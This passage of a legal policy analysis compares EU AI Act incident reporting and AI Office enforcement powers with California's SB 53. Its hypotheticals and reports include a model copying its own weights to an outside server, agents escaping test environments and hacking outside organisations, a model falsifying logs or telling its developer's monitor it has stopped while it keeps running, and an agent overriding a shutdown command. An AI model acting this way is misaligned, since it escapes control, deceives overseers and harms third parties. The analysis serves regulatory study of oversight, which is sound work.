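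Theft of model weights is the harder case because the Act's definition of "serious incident" may not include it, although the five-day deadline is plainly meant to cover it. If a human intruder copies the weights, no AI system has malfunctioned, and perhaps none was running.

The definition also requires one of four harms, and a cybersecurity breach is not among them. On a narrow reading, a voluntary code cannot enlarge a statute, so the five-day limit applies only to breaches that also injure somebody, damage property, irreversibly disrupt infrastructure or infringe fundamental rights. Even on that reading, the limit would cover more breaches than it seems to. An attack that exposes personal data will often breach EU data protection law, which protects a fundamental right, and stolen weights might count as harm to the developer's own property. The *Code of Practice* also supports a broader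 reading, because it calls for interpretation guided by the aim of assessing and reducing systemic risk, and because the drafters must have meant the five-day entry to have some effect.

The wide reading looks better for a successful break-in with a real victim, but it is much weaker when nothing was lost. Suppose a model reaches its own weights and starts to copy them to an outside server, and a firewall stops the transfer. The access alone is exfiltration under the Code's glossary, but the company can argue that nobody suffered any of the four harms in the Act. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026) describes the law as not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before the duty applies, which would matter in a case like this.

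If the company is right, the event is only a near miss. The Code sets no deadline for reporting near misses, but the AI Office may still learn of them later. After a near miss, a signatory may have to reassess its safety framework or update its Model Report, in which it justifies the model's risks to the AI Office. The company should complete the update within "a reasonable amount of time", and the AI Office receives it within five business days of the company's approval. This process is useful for learning from failures, but it could take weeks or months, during which another company's model may have the same flaw.

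### Models that a company keeps in-house

The Act's duties for general-purpose models apply to companies that place a model on the EU market, which the European Commission takes to mean first making it available there, for instance through a download, a cloud service or an API. Developers often use a model internally long before then. Pistillo notes that GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its release. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face attack. If the Act does not cover models used only internally, even a disastrous incident involving one may not have to be reported under Article 55.

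The case for a narrow reading rests on the Act's text. The Act applies to companies that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, but for general-purpose models it mentions only placing them on the market. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Recital 97, in the Act's preamble, adds that the obligations should apply once a model is on the market. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before release or first use, which Apollo Research takes to include training a model and the experiments around it. Zhang Ying concludes from the definitions that serious incident reporting presupposes a model on the market (*欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险*, Huxiu, 2026).

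Such an exemption has a sensible purpose, because a laboratory cannot treat every experiment as a finished product. This reason is less persuasive for incident reporting, because reports are required only after an experiment has hurt somebody.

Recital 97 can also support a wide reading. It treats a model as being on the market when the provider builds it into its own AI system and puts that system into service, which includes supplying the system for the provider's "own use in the Union". So if a developer gives its staff in Paris a coding agent that runs on an unreleased model, the model arguably comes under the Act that day. Pistillo finds this more persuasive than his other argument, that any use in a company's business is already a use "on the market". That argument strains the ordinary meaning of the words.

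The Commission's guidelines cover some internal use. They count a model as on the market if a company uses it in internal processes that are essential to providing a product or service to others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. Weil's *Are You a GPAI Model Provider?* gives two examples. A model that recommends investments is covered even if only a financial firm's staff use it, because it shapes what clients receive. A model that helps employees draft internal reports is not covered. A frontier model that writes much of the code for its developer's commercial products seems closer to the first example, although the developer could argue that the model is not essential because its engineers could manage without it.

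Other passages suggest that the legislators expected trouble before release. Article 55(1)(b) covers risks from a model's development, and Recital 115, on the website artificialintelligenceact.eu, calls for a report if "the development or use of the model causes a serious incident". The Code likewise applies its reporting commitment "along the entire model lifecycle". But these passages may only mean that a company that sells a model must also answer for its development. They best support a duty to report incidents with an in-house model when that model is a variant of one already on sale. The Code's glossary treats differently trained or less restricted versions as the same model, so a company could not easily escape the duty by arguing that it never sold the version without safeguards.

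Pistillo also observes that if the Act covered in-house systems but not in-house general-purpose models, it would regulate the weaker AI inside a company and leave out the most capable. That would be odd, but laws sometimes have odd results, and the duties on general-purpose models are lighter in other respects.

A developer might claim the exemption in Article 2(6) for AI that serves the "sole purpose" of scientific research. Pistillo reads the exemption narrowly, drawing on the EU's chemicals law, which distinguishes scientific research at laboratory scale and under controlled conditions from research to develop products. A model that a company trains only to study how models deceive people might qualify, but a general model that helps to build the next commercial one probably would not.

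| In-house model that causes a serious incident | Narrow reading | Wide reading |
|---|---|---|
| An unreleased version of a model already on sale | Doubtful | Report required |
| A new model that staff in the EU already use for daily work | No report, unless that work is essential to a product or affects people's rights | Report required |
| A new model that only staff outside the EU use | No report | Doubtful |
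| A new model in its first tests, which nobody yet uses for work | No report | Probably no report |

The wide reading is the better one for a model that staff already rely on. It is weakest for a new model in its first tests, where the exemption in Article 2(8) fits best. Unfortunately, that is also when the developer knows least about what the model will do. The exemption does not cover testing "in real world conditions", but the Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial to gather data, which hardly describes an agent that escapes from a simulated environment. Recital 115 would favour a report, but as Pistillo notes, the EU's Court of Justice does not let a recital override an article.

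It is also unclear whether the Act applies if a company tests a model only in California and the model attacks a server in Germany, because the company's "own use" is outside the EU. The Act also covers foreign systems whose output "is used in the Union", but the victim of an attack does not use the system's output in any normal sense.

Legal opinion remains unsettled on which incidents companies must report. Christoph Winter, general editor of the Cambridge Commentary, says many of the law's most consequential provisions have more than one reasonable interpretation (Institute for Law & AI, *Announcing the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law*, 2026). Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, consider the Hugging Face incident reportable but warn that future ones may not be. According to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first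 enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), the EU's investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that hacked outside organisations has also raised the question of whether companies must report models that escape from testing. The Commission could reduce the doubt by revising its guidelines, but these do not bind the Court of Justice. Until the court rules, cautious companies will report escapes from their test environments, but those that prefer not to will have a respectable legal argument.

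## What the EU's AI Office can do after a report

The AI Act sets no deadline for the AI Office to respond when a company reports a serious incident under Article 55. A national authority, by contrast, has seven days to take appropriate measures after a report under Article 73. For general-purpose models, the Act lists powers that the European Commission "may" use, so the Commission decides whether to use them.

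The Commission has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026, a year after the companies' duties began, according to its *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Its main powers under the AI Act cover information (European Commission, *Article 91*), evaluations (*Article 92*), corrective measures (*Article 93*) and fines (*Article 101*). The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out much of the procedure. It entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

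The Act lets the AI Office itself open a dialogue or start an evaluation. It gives "the Commission", which includes the Office, the power to request information, access and measures and to impose fines. This division can affect how quickly the EU acts, since a formal Commission decision may need approval from people well above the Office.

### Asking questions

The mildest step is a *structured dialogue*, in which the AI Office talks to the company before requesting information, access or a measure. The Office doesn't have to meet any legal condition to start one, and it can skip the dialogue if time is short. A company can't be fined for declining to take part.

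Under Article 91, the Commission can request the documentation that the Act requires a company to keep, including its records of serious incidents, and any other information the Commission needs to assess compliance. An official who only wants to know whether an attack is still under way would have to tie the question to compliance, which should be easy because companies have a duty to reduce systemic risks.

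The request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information required, the deadline and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. There is no minimum reply period, so the Commission could in principle ask for an answer within a day. But under the implementing regulation, time limits start on the next working day. The company can ask for an extension, but the Commission may refuse if an extension would harm the investigation.

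### Testing the model

Under Article 92, the AI Office can conduct its own evaluation of a model if the answers to an information request were insufficient to assess compliance. It can also do so to investigate systemic risks at EU level, "in particular" after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* treats the alert as the second ground, but the words "in particular" suggest that the Office can investigate a systemic risk without an alert.

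The Office must first consult the AI Board, which consists of representatives of the member states, but it does not need the Board's consent. The Board met on 18 November 2026 and expects to meet next in early March, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). An urgent consultation would therefore have to take place between meetings.

The Commission then adopts a decision that specifies what access the company must provide and by when. The implementing regulation allows a great deal:

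- the model's weights and source code;
- the infrastructure that hosts the model;
- the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it runs;
- every level of access that the company's own employees have.

The Commission can require the company to switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing. It may appoint outside experts, either directly from the scientific panel or after an open call. When judging their independence, it must consider any contracts they had with model providers over at least the previous 12 months.

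An evaluation of this kind is useful for finding out whether a model could repeat an attack, but less useful for establishing what the model did during the reported incident, because that evidence is in the company's logs. The Commission would normally request those logs under Article 91.

### Asking for a fix or a withdrawal

Under Article 93, the Commission may request measures "where necessary and appropriate". There are three kinds:

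- steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and the appointment of an EU representative;
- measures to mitigate a risk, if an Article 92 evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk at EU level;
- restricting the model's availability on the market, withdrawing it or recalling it.

Oddly, the text requires an evaluation before the Commission can request a new safeguard, but not before it can request a withdrawal. A court would probably still expect solid evidence for a withdrawal, under the general EU principle of proportionality. The compliance item omits Article 55, so the Commission cannot use it to request a missing incident report. It would have to ask for the information under Article 91 or pursue a fine.

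In September 2026, the Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that "in extreme cases" the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had not previously raised a recall publicly over specific incidents, and describes Article 93 as a power to order measures. However, the Act uses the word "request". Articles 91 and 92 state that the company "shall" supply the information or access, but Article 93 has no matching sentence for measures. A company that refuses a measure only becomes liable to a fine, and the model can stay on sale in the meantime.

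If a provider of a model with systemic risk offers commitments during the structured dialogue, the Commission can make them binding by decision and declare that it sees no further grounds for action. If the provider later breaks them, the Commission can reopen any fine proceedings it has closed. This route depends on the provider's cooperation, so it is of little help against one that denies there is a problem.

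The danger might remain even if a company complies with the AI Office. Withdrawing a model from the EU market does not affect a copy running in its developer's laboratory in California. A developer also cannot easily recall an open-weight model, because others may already have downloaded the weights.

### Fines

A fine can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage becomes the higher figure once turnover passes €500 million, and a company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million. The Commission must find that the company acted intentionally or negligently in one of four ways:

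1. it infringed the relevant provisions of the Act;
2. it failed to comply with an information request, or gave incorrect, incomplete or misleading information;
3. it failed to comply with a measure requested under Article 93;
4. it failed to give access for an evaluation.

So a late incident report could lead to a fine under the first ground, and a misleading answer to a follow-up question could lead to one under the second.

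Before fining a company, the Commission must send it the preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply in writing, in up to 50 pages. The Commission must also take into account any commitments the company made under the *Code of Practice*. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission has five years to impose a fine. Each formal step in an investigation, such as an information request, restarts that period, up to a total of ten years, or longer if a court case suspends it.

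Article 101 also mentions a "periodic penalty payment", which in EU law usually means a sum for each day that a company fails to comply. But the list of what the Commission may impose contains only fines. A daily penalty would put much more pressure than a fine on a company that was refusing to withdraw a model.

### An alarm that does not depend on the company

The powers above do not require an incident report. Under *Article 90* of the Act, a scientific panel may also warn the AI Office of a danger by sending it a *qualified alert*. The Commission appointed the panel's 60 independent experts in June 2026, according to its press release *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026).

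The scientific panel can issue an alert if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level". An alert doesn't require actual harm, so it could cover a near miss that falls outside the definition of a serious incident. The panel can also issue an alert if it suspects that a model meets the conditions for the systemic-risk class. The Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* explains that this kind of alert may lead the Commission to designate the model, and its provider would then have to report serious incidents.

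An alert must include a contact at the company, the relevant facts and the panel's reasons. According to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025), at least a simple majority of the panel's members must vote for it. That is 31 votes if all 60 seats are filled. The AI Office must provide a secure channel for alerts. After informing the AI Board, the Commission can choose whether to use its powers to assess the matter.

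The panel's main difficulty is finding out about a danger in the first place. Most members work in academia and have no automatic access to a company's internal logs. If a third of its members authorise it, the panel can ask the Commission to request information from a provider, which helps if somebody already suspects a problem. The AI Office has also opened a whistleblower tool, a complaint tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on other companies' models. An employee who uses the whistleblower tool is probably a more realistic source of information about an incident inside a laboratory than the panel is.

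### What could happen within hours or days

The Commission's fastest formal power is outside the four main articles. Article 5(3) of the implementing regulation lets it order *interim measures* by decision before it opens proceedings for a fine. These include "preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available on the market". There are two conditions:

- The matter must be urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, because of safety requirements, or on other public-interest grounds that the Act covers.
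- The Commission must make a prima facie finding that the company has infringed the Act, meaning that the evidence points to an infringement at first sight.

This is an order rather than a request, and it requires no prior evaluation or consultation of the AI Board. Article 94 of the Act (as reproduced by Springlex, 2024) gives companies procedural rights borrowed from Article 18 of the EU's product regulation. Article 18 normally gives a company at least ten working days to respond before an authority acts, but in urgent cases the authority can act first and hear the company afterwards. On paper, then, the Commission could issue an interim order within a day or two of an incident report.

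The main weakness is the requirement of an infringement. A dangerous incident does not prove that the company broke the law, and if the Act does not cover a model still in testing, there may be no infringement at all. A late or missing report could serve as the infringement, because it breaches Article 55, but it would be hard to justify taking a model off the market over late reporting alone. The Commission would more likely argue that the incident revealed inadequate security or risk mitigation, which would also breach Article 55.

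A company could also argue that the Commission has given itself a power to order interim measures that the legislators did not grant. Articles 90 to 93 and 101 do not mention interim measures, and the Commission adopted its regulation under clauses that authorise it to set detailed arrangements for evaluations and fine proceedings. The Commission could reasonably reply that in 1980, in a competition case brought by the retailer Camera Care, the Court of Justice accepted that the Commission had an implied power to take interim measures, although the regulation of the time did not mention one. It is unclear whether the court would extend that to AI models. Disobeying an interim order is also not one of the four grounds for a fine, although the infringement behind the order could still lead to one.

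The Act fixes few of the relevant periods, so the speeds in this table are estimates based on the steps involved.

| Power | Plausible speed | Main obstacle | If the company refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured dialogue | Same day | Depends on goodwill | No penalty |
| Information request | Days | The period starts on the next working day, and the company may ask for more time | Fine |
| Evaluation | Weeks | Consulting the Board, arranging access and running the tests | Fine for denying access |
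| Request to mitigate a risk | Weeks or months | Needs an evaluation first | Fine |
| Request to restrict, withdraw or recall | Days if urgent, otherwise weeks | The company's right to be heard, and proportionality | Fine |
| Interim measure | A day or two | Needs a prima facie infringement | Unclear |
| Fine | Months | Preliminary findings and at least 21 days for a reply | Court proceedings |

If an AI agent were attacking hospitals on a Saturday night, the AI Office's best first step would be to call the developer, which requires no legal power. Senior officials might adopt an interim order on Sunday if enough of them were available.

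### The first requests, August to December 2026

The Commission's first use of these powers was much slower and more cautious. On 24 August 2026, some weeks after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, the AI Office sent its first formal information requests to providers of general-purpose models. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer who represents such providers, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the requests were titled "Simple request for information" and that providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55.

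Under EU competition law, a company may leave a "simple" request for information unanswered, though it can be fined for a misleading answer. Only a request made by formal decision obliges it to reply. The AI Act makes no such distinction, and Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply with any Article 91 request. The Commission nevertheless seems to have adopted the two-step practice. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, it can follow an unanswered request with a second one, after which the company risks a fine if it still doesn't reply. That is reasonable for routine supervision, but in an emergency the extra round of correspondence would waste time.

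Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner for technology, told Euractiv what the safety questions covered:

- cybersecurity and the physical protection of infrastructure, including how companies stop humans or an AI from stealing a model;
- how much access companies give to outside evaluators, and what they do with safety recommendations from outside;
- how they monitor the use of a model after release.

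Separate questions about copyright went to more than 30 companies. Virkkunen did not name the recipients of the safety requests, but said that some providers received none because the Commission was already in close dialogue with them. So the August requests were a general inspection of safety practices, and it is unclear whether OpenAI and Anthropic were among the first recipients.

The questions about specific incidents came later. Both companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report summarised in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). *KI-Angriffe* (dpa-AFX, 2026) reported that by 9 October the Commission had demanded information from both companies about the cyberattacks. According to the European Commission, the scientific panel held a special meeting the same day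 to discuss models escaping control, how well people can monitor them, and AI that improves itself.

In November the Commission asked the two companies for more information. According to Uuk, its questions covered the number of incidents, where they had affected the EU, how the companies had changed their safety practices in response, and reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. An open letter from three civil society groups, supported by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, urged EU leaders to back the "full escalation ladder", from evaluations to fines and removal from the market.

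*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports, citing Bloomberg, that the Commission was assessing the two companies' replies on 6 December and could open formal proceedings as early as that month. Opening proceedings would start the process that could lead to a fine. The Commission can evaluate a model or request its withdrawal before opening them.

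Four months after its powers took effect, the Commission's only known formal steps were information requests. This is not a fair test of its emergency powers, because the attack on Hugging Face ended before 2 August and there was no ongoing attack for an interim order to interrupt. But the sequence does show that when a company cooperates to some extent, the Commission first accepts voluntary documents, then asks formally, and then asks again. A report that arrived during an attack would need a different procedure, and the Act does not set one out.

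### Thirty-six people

The AI Office unit that evaluates the most advanced models had 36 staff in July 2026, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*. In May, five members of the European Parliament from several political groups warned the Commission that the Office's resources did not seem to match its tasks. The Office and its outside evaluators had also struggled to get access to some frontier models, including Anthropic's Mythos.

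The formal power to demand access took effect in August, and the AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing. By 10 September, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Cornelißen. The scientific panel can also supply evaluators, although most of its members have other jobs.

The unit's 36 people might manage a few careful evaluations a year, but to answer incident reports at any hour, they would need to keep one desk staffed day and night. That takes about five full-time employees, roughly a seventh of the unit, and the Act does not require the AI Office to have such a desk.

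## California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) opens with findings that timely incident reports are essential for telling authorities about "ongoing and emerging risks to public safety", which is close to what an emergency planner would want. The law also clearly covers in-house models, whereas their coverage under Article 55 of the EU's AI Act is in doubt. It defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, whether or not the developer has released it, so an incident inside a company's own laboratory can be reportable.

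But the definition of a "critical safety incident", not the findings, determines which incidents a company must report. That definition mostly covers harm that has already happened.

### Four kinds of incident

The statute lists four kinds of critical safety incident, and New York and Illinois later adopted the same list:

1. unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or modification or exfiltration of them, "that results in death or bodily injury";
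2. harm from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk";
3. loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
4. a frontier model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer, under several further conditions.

Only deception is reportable before anyone suffers harm, partly because of late amendments. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's September bill analysis, *SB 53* (2025), notes that legislators responded to the bill's opponents by narrowing some categories to events that "actually result in harm".

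The harm requirement makes the least sense for stolen weights. Copying a file injures nobody, so the theft of even a very dangerous model isn't reportable when it happens. It becomes reportable if someone later uses the model to hurt a person and the developer learns of the connection. The act's chapter on whistleblowers has a second definition of "critical safety incident", which also covers thefts of weights that lead only to property damage. That definition helps determine which employees the chapter protects, but doesn't extend the duty to report.

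The catastrophe category starts from the figures of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. An earlier version of the bill set the number of deaths at 100, according to the California Assembly. The harm must come from a single incident in which a frontier model does one of three things:

- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
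- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision";
- evades the control of its developer or user.

Apart from weapons, the category largely leaves out disasters that people cause with an AI's help. Kyla Guru, a cyber threats policy manager at Anthropic, told California legislators in August 2026 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Anthropic's model in an espionage campaign against 30 organisations, and that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work (transcript in CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2026). If a similar campaign caused $2 billion in damage, the developer could still argue that the people behind it had provided meaningful oversight.

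The harm must also come from a single incident. If an agent stole $2 million from each of 600 companies, it would take $1.2 billion in total, but its developer could describe the thefts as 600 incidents. And because a catastrophic risk must be "foreseeable", a developer might claim that a wholly novel disaster was never such a risk. That argument would be hard to make in public, but perhaps easier in a private discussion about whether to file.

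The statute doesn't say how much harm must occur before a catastrophic risk has "materialized". Suppose a criminal uses a model to attack a hospital network, and the attack could have killed hundreds of people but injures two. The more natural reading is that a risk of mass casualties has not materialized. A wider reading would count any harm from the kind of event that made the risk catastrophic. The act's instruction that it be interpreted "liberally" in line with its purposes gives this reading some support.

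A loss of control is reportable if it injures even one person. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, told the August hearing that it would have to threaten 50 people or $1 billion in damage, but that is the test for a catastrophic risk. Because a loss of control must cause a physical injury to be reportable, an agent that escapes control and destroys $900 million worth of data without hurting anyone would meet neither test.

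SB 53 also leaves "loss of control" undefined. John Lindsay, who works on strategic security at OpenAI, said at the hearing that the term has technical and legal meanings, and that the company considers factors such as whether the model is working towards the objective it was given and whether humans could contain its actions. If the first factor is given much weight, an agent that does great damage while pursuing its assigned task might never count as out of control.

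### A model that deceives its developer

The deception category is the only one that could produce a warning before the first injury. It applies only if five conditions hold together:

1. The model uses "deceptive techniques", which the law doesn't define.
2. It uses them against its own developer.
3. Their purpose is to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. A model that lies about the quality of its work, for instance, doesn't meet this condition unless the lie helps it to avoid supervision.
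4. The deception happens outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior".
5. It happens in a manner that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

SB 53's exemption for evaluations covers only tests that are meant to provoke deception. A developer can't rely on it if an agent falsifies its logs during a test of its hacking or coding skills. Mission Local describes the law as covering incidents "outside of an evaluation", which makes the exemption seem broader than it is.

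The condition about catastrophic risk is much harder to apply, because the statute gives no baseline for measuring the increase. The developer's own latest risk assessment is an obvious candidate, but a company that has already concluded that its models sometimes hide their actions could then argue that another case shows no increase in risk. A more pessimistic assessment would therefore make it harder for any incident to become reportable. A regulator could reply that an actual deception demonstrates a risk that the developer had treated as theoretical.

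An engineer might recognise falsified logs in an afternoon, but deciding whether they reveal a greater chance of 50 deaths could take weeks of analysis, which the company does in private. Although requiring that finding is reasonable in a law that aims to avoid trivial reports, it makes the reports a poor source of early warning.

The following cases show how the four categories work together.

| Event | Must the developer report it? |
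|---|---|
| An agent gets into a hospital's systems without permission and wipes patient records, but no patient comes to harm | No, unless the damage exceeds $1 billion or the agent deceived its developer as described above |
| The same agent's actions lead to a wrong drug dose that injures one patient | Yes, if the developer had lost control of the agent |
| A thief uses a stolen model to blackmail a bank | No, unless someone is injured or the losses reach the catastrophic level |
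| A model tells its developer's monitor that it has stopped, and keeps running | Only if this demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk |
| An agent deceives the security staff of the customer that uses it | No, because the developer is not the target |
| An agent openly overrides a command to shut down | No, unless somebody is hurt, because nothing about it is deceptive |

### Fifteen days, or 24 hours

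A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to Cal OES within 15 days of "discovering" it. The 15 days start when the developer discovers an event that meets the definition, which can be long after the problem began. Suppose a thief copies a model's weights on 1 March and uses them to injure somebody in August, and the developer learns of the injury and its cause on 10 October. The report is due on 25 October, almost eight months after the theft, even if the developer noticed the theft the same night.

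Business groups objected that 15 days was too rigid, since a company might not know all the facts by then, and they asked for at least 60 days to correct violations. Under the law, a developer that learns more after its initial report "may" file an amended one but doesn't have to, so a badly wrong early report can stand uncorrected. Signatories of the EU's Code of Practice, by contrast, must provide an update at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident.

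A developer that learns such an incident could very soon kill or seriously injure someone must disclose it within 24 hours. The 15-day report provides no emergency warning, and this rule only partly fills that gap because it covers only events that are already critical safety incidents. Outside the deception category, those require harm, so the 24-hour notice usually concerns the danger of a second injury after the first has occurred.

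If an agent escaped its developer's control and took over a chemical plant's control system but had not yet hurt anyone, this would not be a critical safety incident under a literal reading of SB 53. The developer would have no duty to warn anybody unless the agent had also deceived it in the way the law describes. A court might well read the law more broadly, since legislators are very unlikely to have wanted a company to wait until someone was hurt. Most companies would presumably call for help anyway, but a government that wants a dependable trigger for action needs something firmer than these expectations.

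The choice of recipient also complicates an emergency response. The developer must notify an authority "that is appropriate based on the nature of that incident", which can be any law enforcement or public safety agency with jurisdiction. Cal OES might qualify, but the developer chooses the agency and does not have to pick it.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had a sensible reason for this. It argued that if a developer detects its model helping to create a bioweapon, for example, law enforcement can respond more swiftly and effectively than Cal OES. That is probably right when the danger is in a known place, such as a house with a laboratory in the basement. It is less convincing for an agent spreading through servers in several states. The developer might call the San Francisco police, the FBI or the federal cybersecurity agency CISA, and could justify each choice.

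SB 53 does not require the authority that receives a developer's alert about imminent danger to tell California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). The developer must still report the incident to Cal OES itself, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection says that the 15-day limit continues to apply to that report. If a developer discovers an incident and an imminent danger at 9 a.m. on 2 March, it must alert an appropriate authority, such as the local police, by 9 a.m. on 3 March, but Cal OES may not receive a report until 17 March, two weeks later.

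In practice the gap would probably be shorter. Jonathan Snow, the deputy director who runs Cal OES's Homeland Security Division, told the August hearing that his staff coordinate directly with CISA, the FBI and the fusion centres, where police and other agencies pool intelligence. News of a serious incident might reach Cal OES through them within hours, but only if the police officer or federal agent who took the AI company's call recognised that its strange report was an emergency for the whole state.

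SB 53 doesn't specify what the 24-hour notice must contain. It says the developer must disclose the incident "as required by law", which is ambiguous. The phrase may only mean that the developer must follow other laws when it makes the disclosure. If it instead means that the notice is due only where another law already requires one, the 24-hour rule adds very little.

### Four facts, in confidence

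For the report to Cal OES, the statute asks for four things:

- the date of the incident;
- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident;
- a "short and plain statement" describing it;
- whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model.

The list omits several facts that an emergency official would want first, such as whether the incident is continuing, which model is involved, what the developer has done to stop it and whom to call. Cal OES could presumably add questions about these to its form, because the statute sets only the minimum contents of the reporting mechanism. But SB 53 doesn't clearly require developers to answer additional questions.

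Having to explain why an incident qualifies may also discourage companies from reporting incidents they are unsure about. They would have to argue in writing to the state that their own model caused an injury or became more likely to cause a catastrophe. The EU's template, by contrast, allows a company to say that it only suspects its model was involved.

SB 53 exempts these reports from California's Public Records Act, so Cal OES can refuse requests for them from journalists and other members of the public. CalMatters (2025) counts this among the ways the law falls short of full public visibility. Legislators justified the exemption by saying that disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. That concern is fair while a vulnerability remains unfixed, but the exemption has no end date. Cal OES can still issue a public warning in its own words.

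### What Cal OES can do with a report

Cal OES must review every incident report from a frontier developer, and it may review reports from the public. The statute sets no deadline for the review and doesn't specify what should follow it.

Cal OES or the attorney general may then send the report to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or "appropriate state agencies". Before doing so, they must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. So a report can reach people with emergency powers only if an official decides to pass it on after weighing these risks. The list of recipients leaves out city and county governments, other states, and private companies such as power grid operators, even though they are often the ones who need to disconnect something.

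Large frontier developers must also send Cal OES summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models, whether or not an incident has occurred. These are due every three months, or on "another reasonable schedule" that the developer chooses. Snow expects them to help his staff identify patterns of risk that attackers might exploit. A summary that described a model's growing ability to evade monitoring could in principle give earlier warning than any incident report. But Cal OES must restrict access to staff with a specific need to know, and the clause that allows it to pass on incident reports doesn't mention these summaries. It is therefore less clear than it should be whether Cal OES could show the governor an alarming summary.

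Cal OES must also produce a yearly report with anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. The first is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in a register of agency reports. Anonymity will be hard to maintain because only a handful of companies train models of this size. The yearly report will be useful for learning once there are incidents to include, but it has no role in an emergency.

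The text of SB 53 gives Cal OES no power to do any of the following:

- order a developer to shut down, pause or withdraw a model;
- compel a developer to provide further facts, documents or logs;
- inspect a company's premises or systems;
- fine a company that ignores its questions.

Cal OES can ask for these things, and a company facing a public crisis may well agree. Other laws may also help, since SB 53 leaves duties under them intact. But Cal OES depends far more on voluntary cooperation than the EU's AI Office does, because the AI Office can back an information request with the threat of a fine.

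Under SB 53, Cal OES could eventually receive no reports from some developers. It may designate a federal law or guidance document with equivalent or stricter reporting standards, and a developer that follows it then complies with SB 53's reporting rules, even if the federal rule doesn't require any report to California. This would spare companies duplicate paperwork, and nationwide reporting might be better for everyone, but California would depend on the federal government to pass on warnings. The act also doesn't apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal body. Cities can't fill these gaps with their own ordinances, because the act overrides local rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

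### The attorney general's part

Only the attorney general can enforce the reporting duty, by filing a civil lawsuit. A large frontier developer that fails to report an incident faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity. The bill originally set the maximum at $10 million.

A $1 million penalty is about 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold that makes it count as large. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, it is 0.005%, whereas the EU could fine that company up to 3%. A company that thinks a report would invite lawsuits or frighten investors might find the penalty cheap. Bad publicity from concealing an injury would probably deter it more than the penalty.

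The penalty clause also applies only to *large* frontier developers. A smaller company that trains a frontier model has the same duty to report, but SB 53 sets no penalty if it fails to do so.

SB 53 also penalizes large developers for violating their own frameworks, which may prove more useful than the reporting rule. Large developers must publish and follow a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risk, including how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. If a company's framework promises to alert the government within a day of any theft of model weights, breaking that promise is a violation, even if the theft itself is not reportable. A company can avoid this exposure by promising less, and the law does not specify how quickly a framework must require the company to respond.

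The attorney general can also get information from employees. SB 53 protects staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may go to the attorney general if they have reasonable cause to believe that their company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the act. They don't have to wait for an injury, so they can lawfully report a danger before the company is required to. Late amendments removed contractors from this protection, which excludes many external testers who might see a problem first.

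### The portal and its first year

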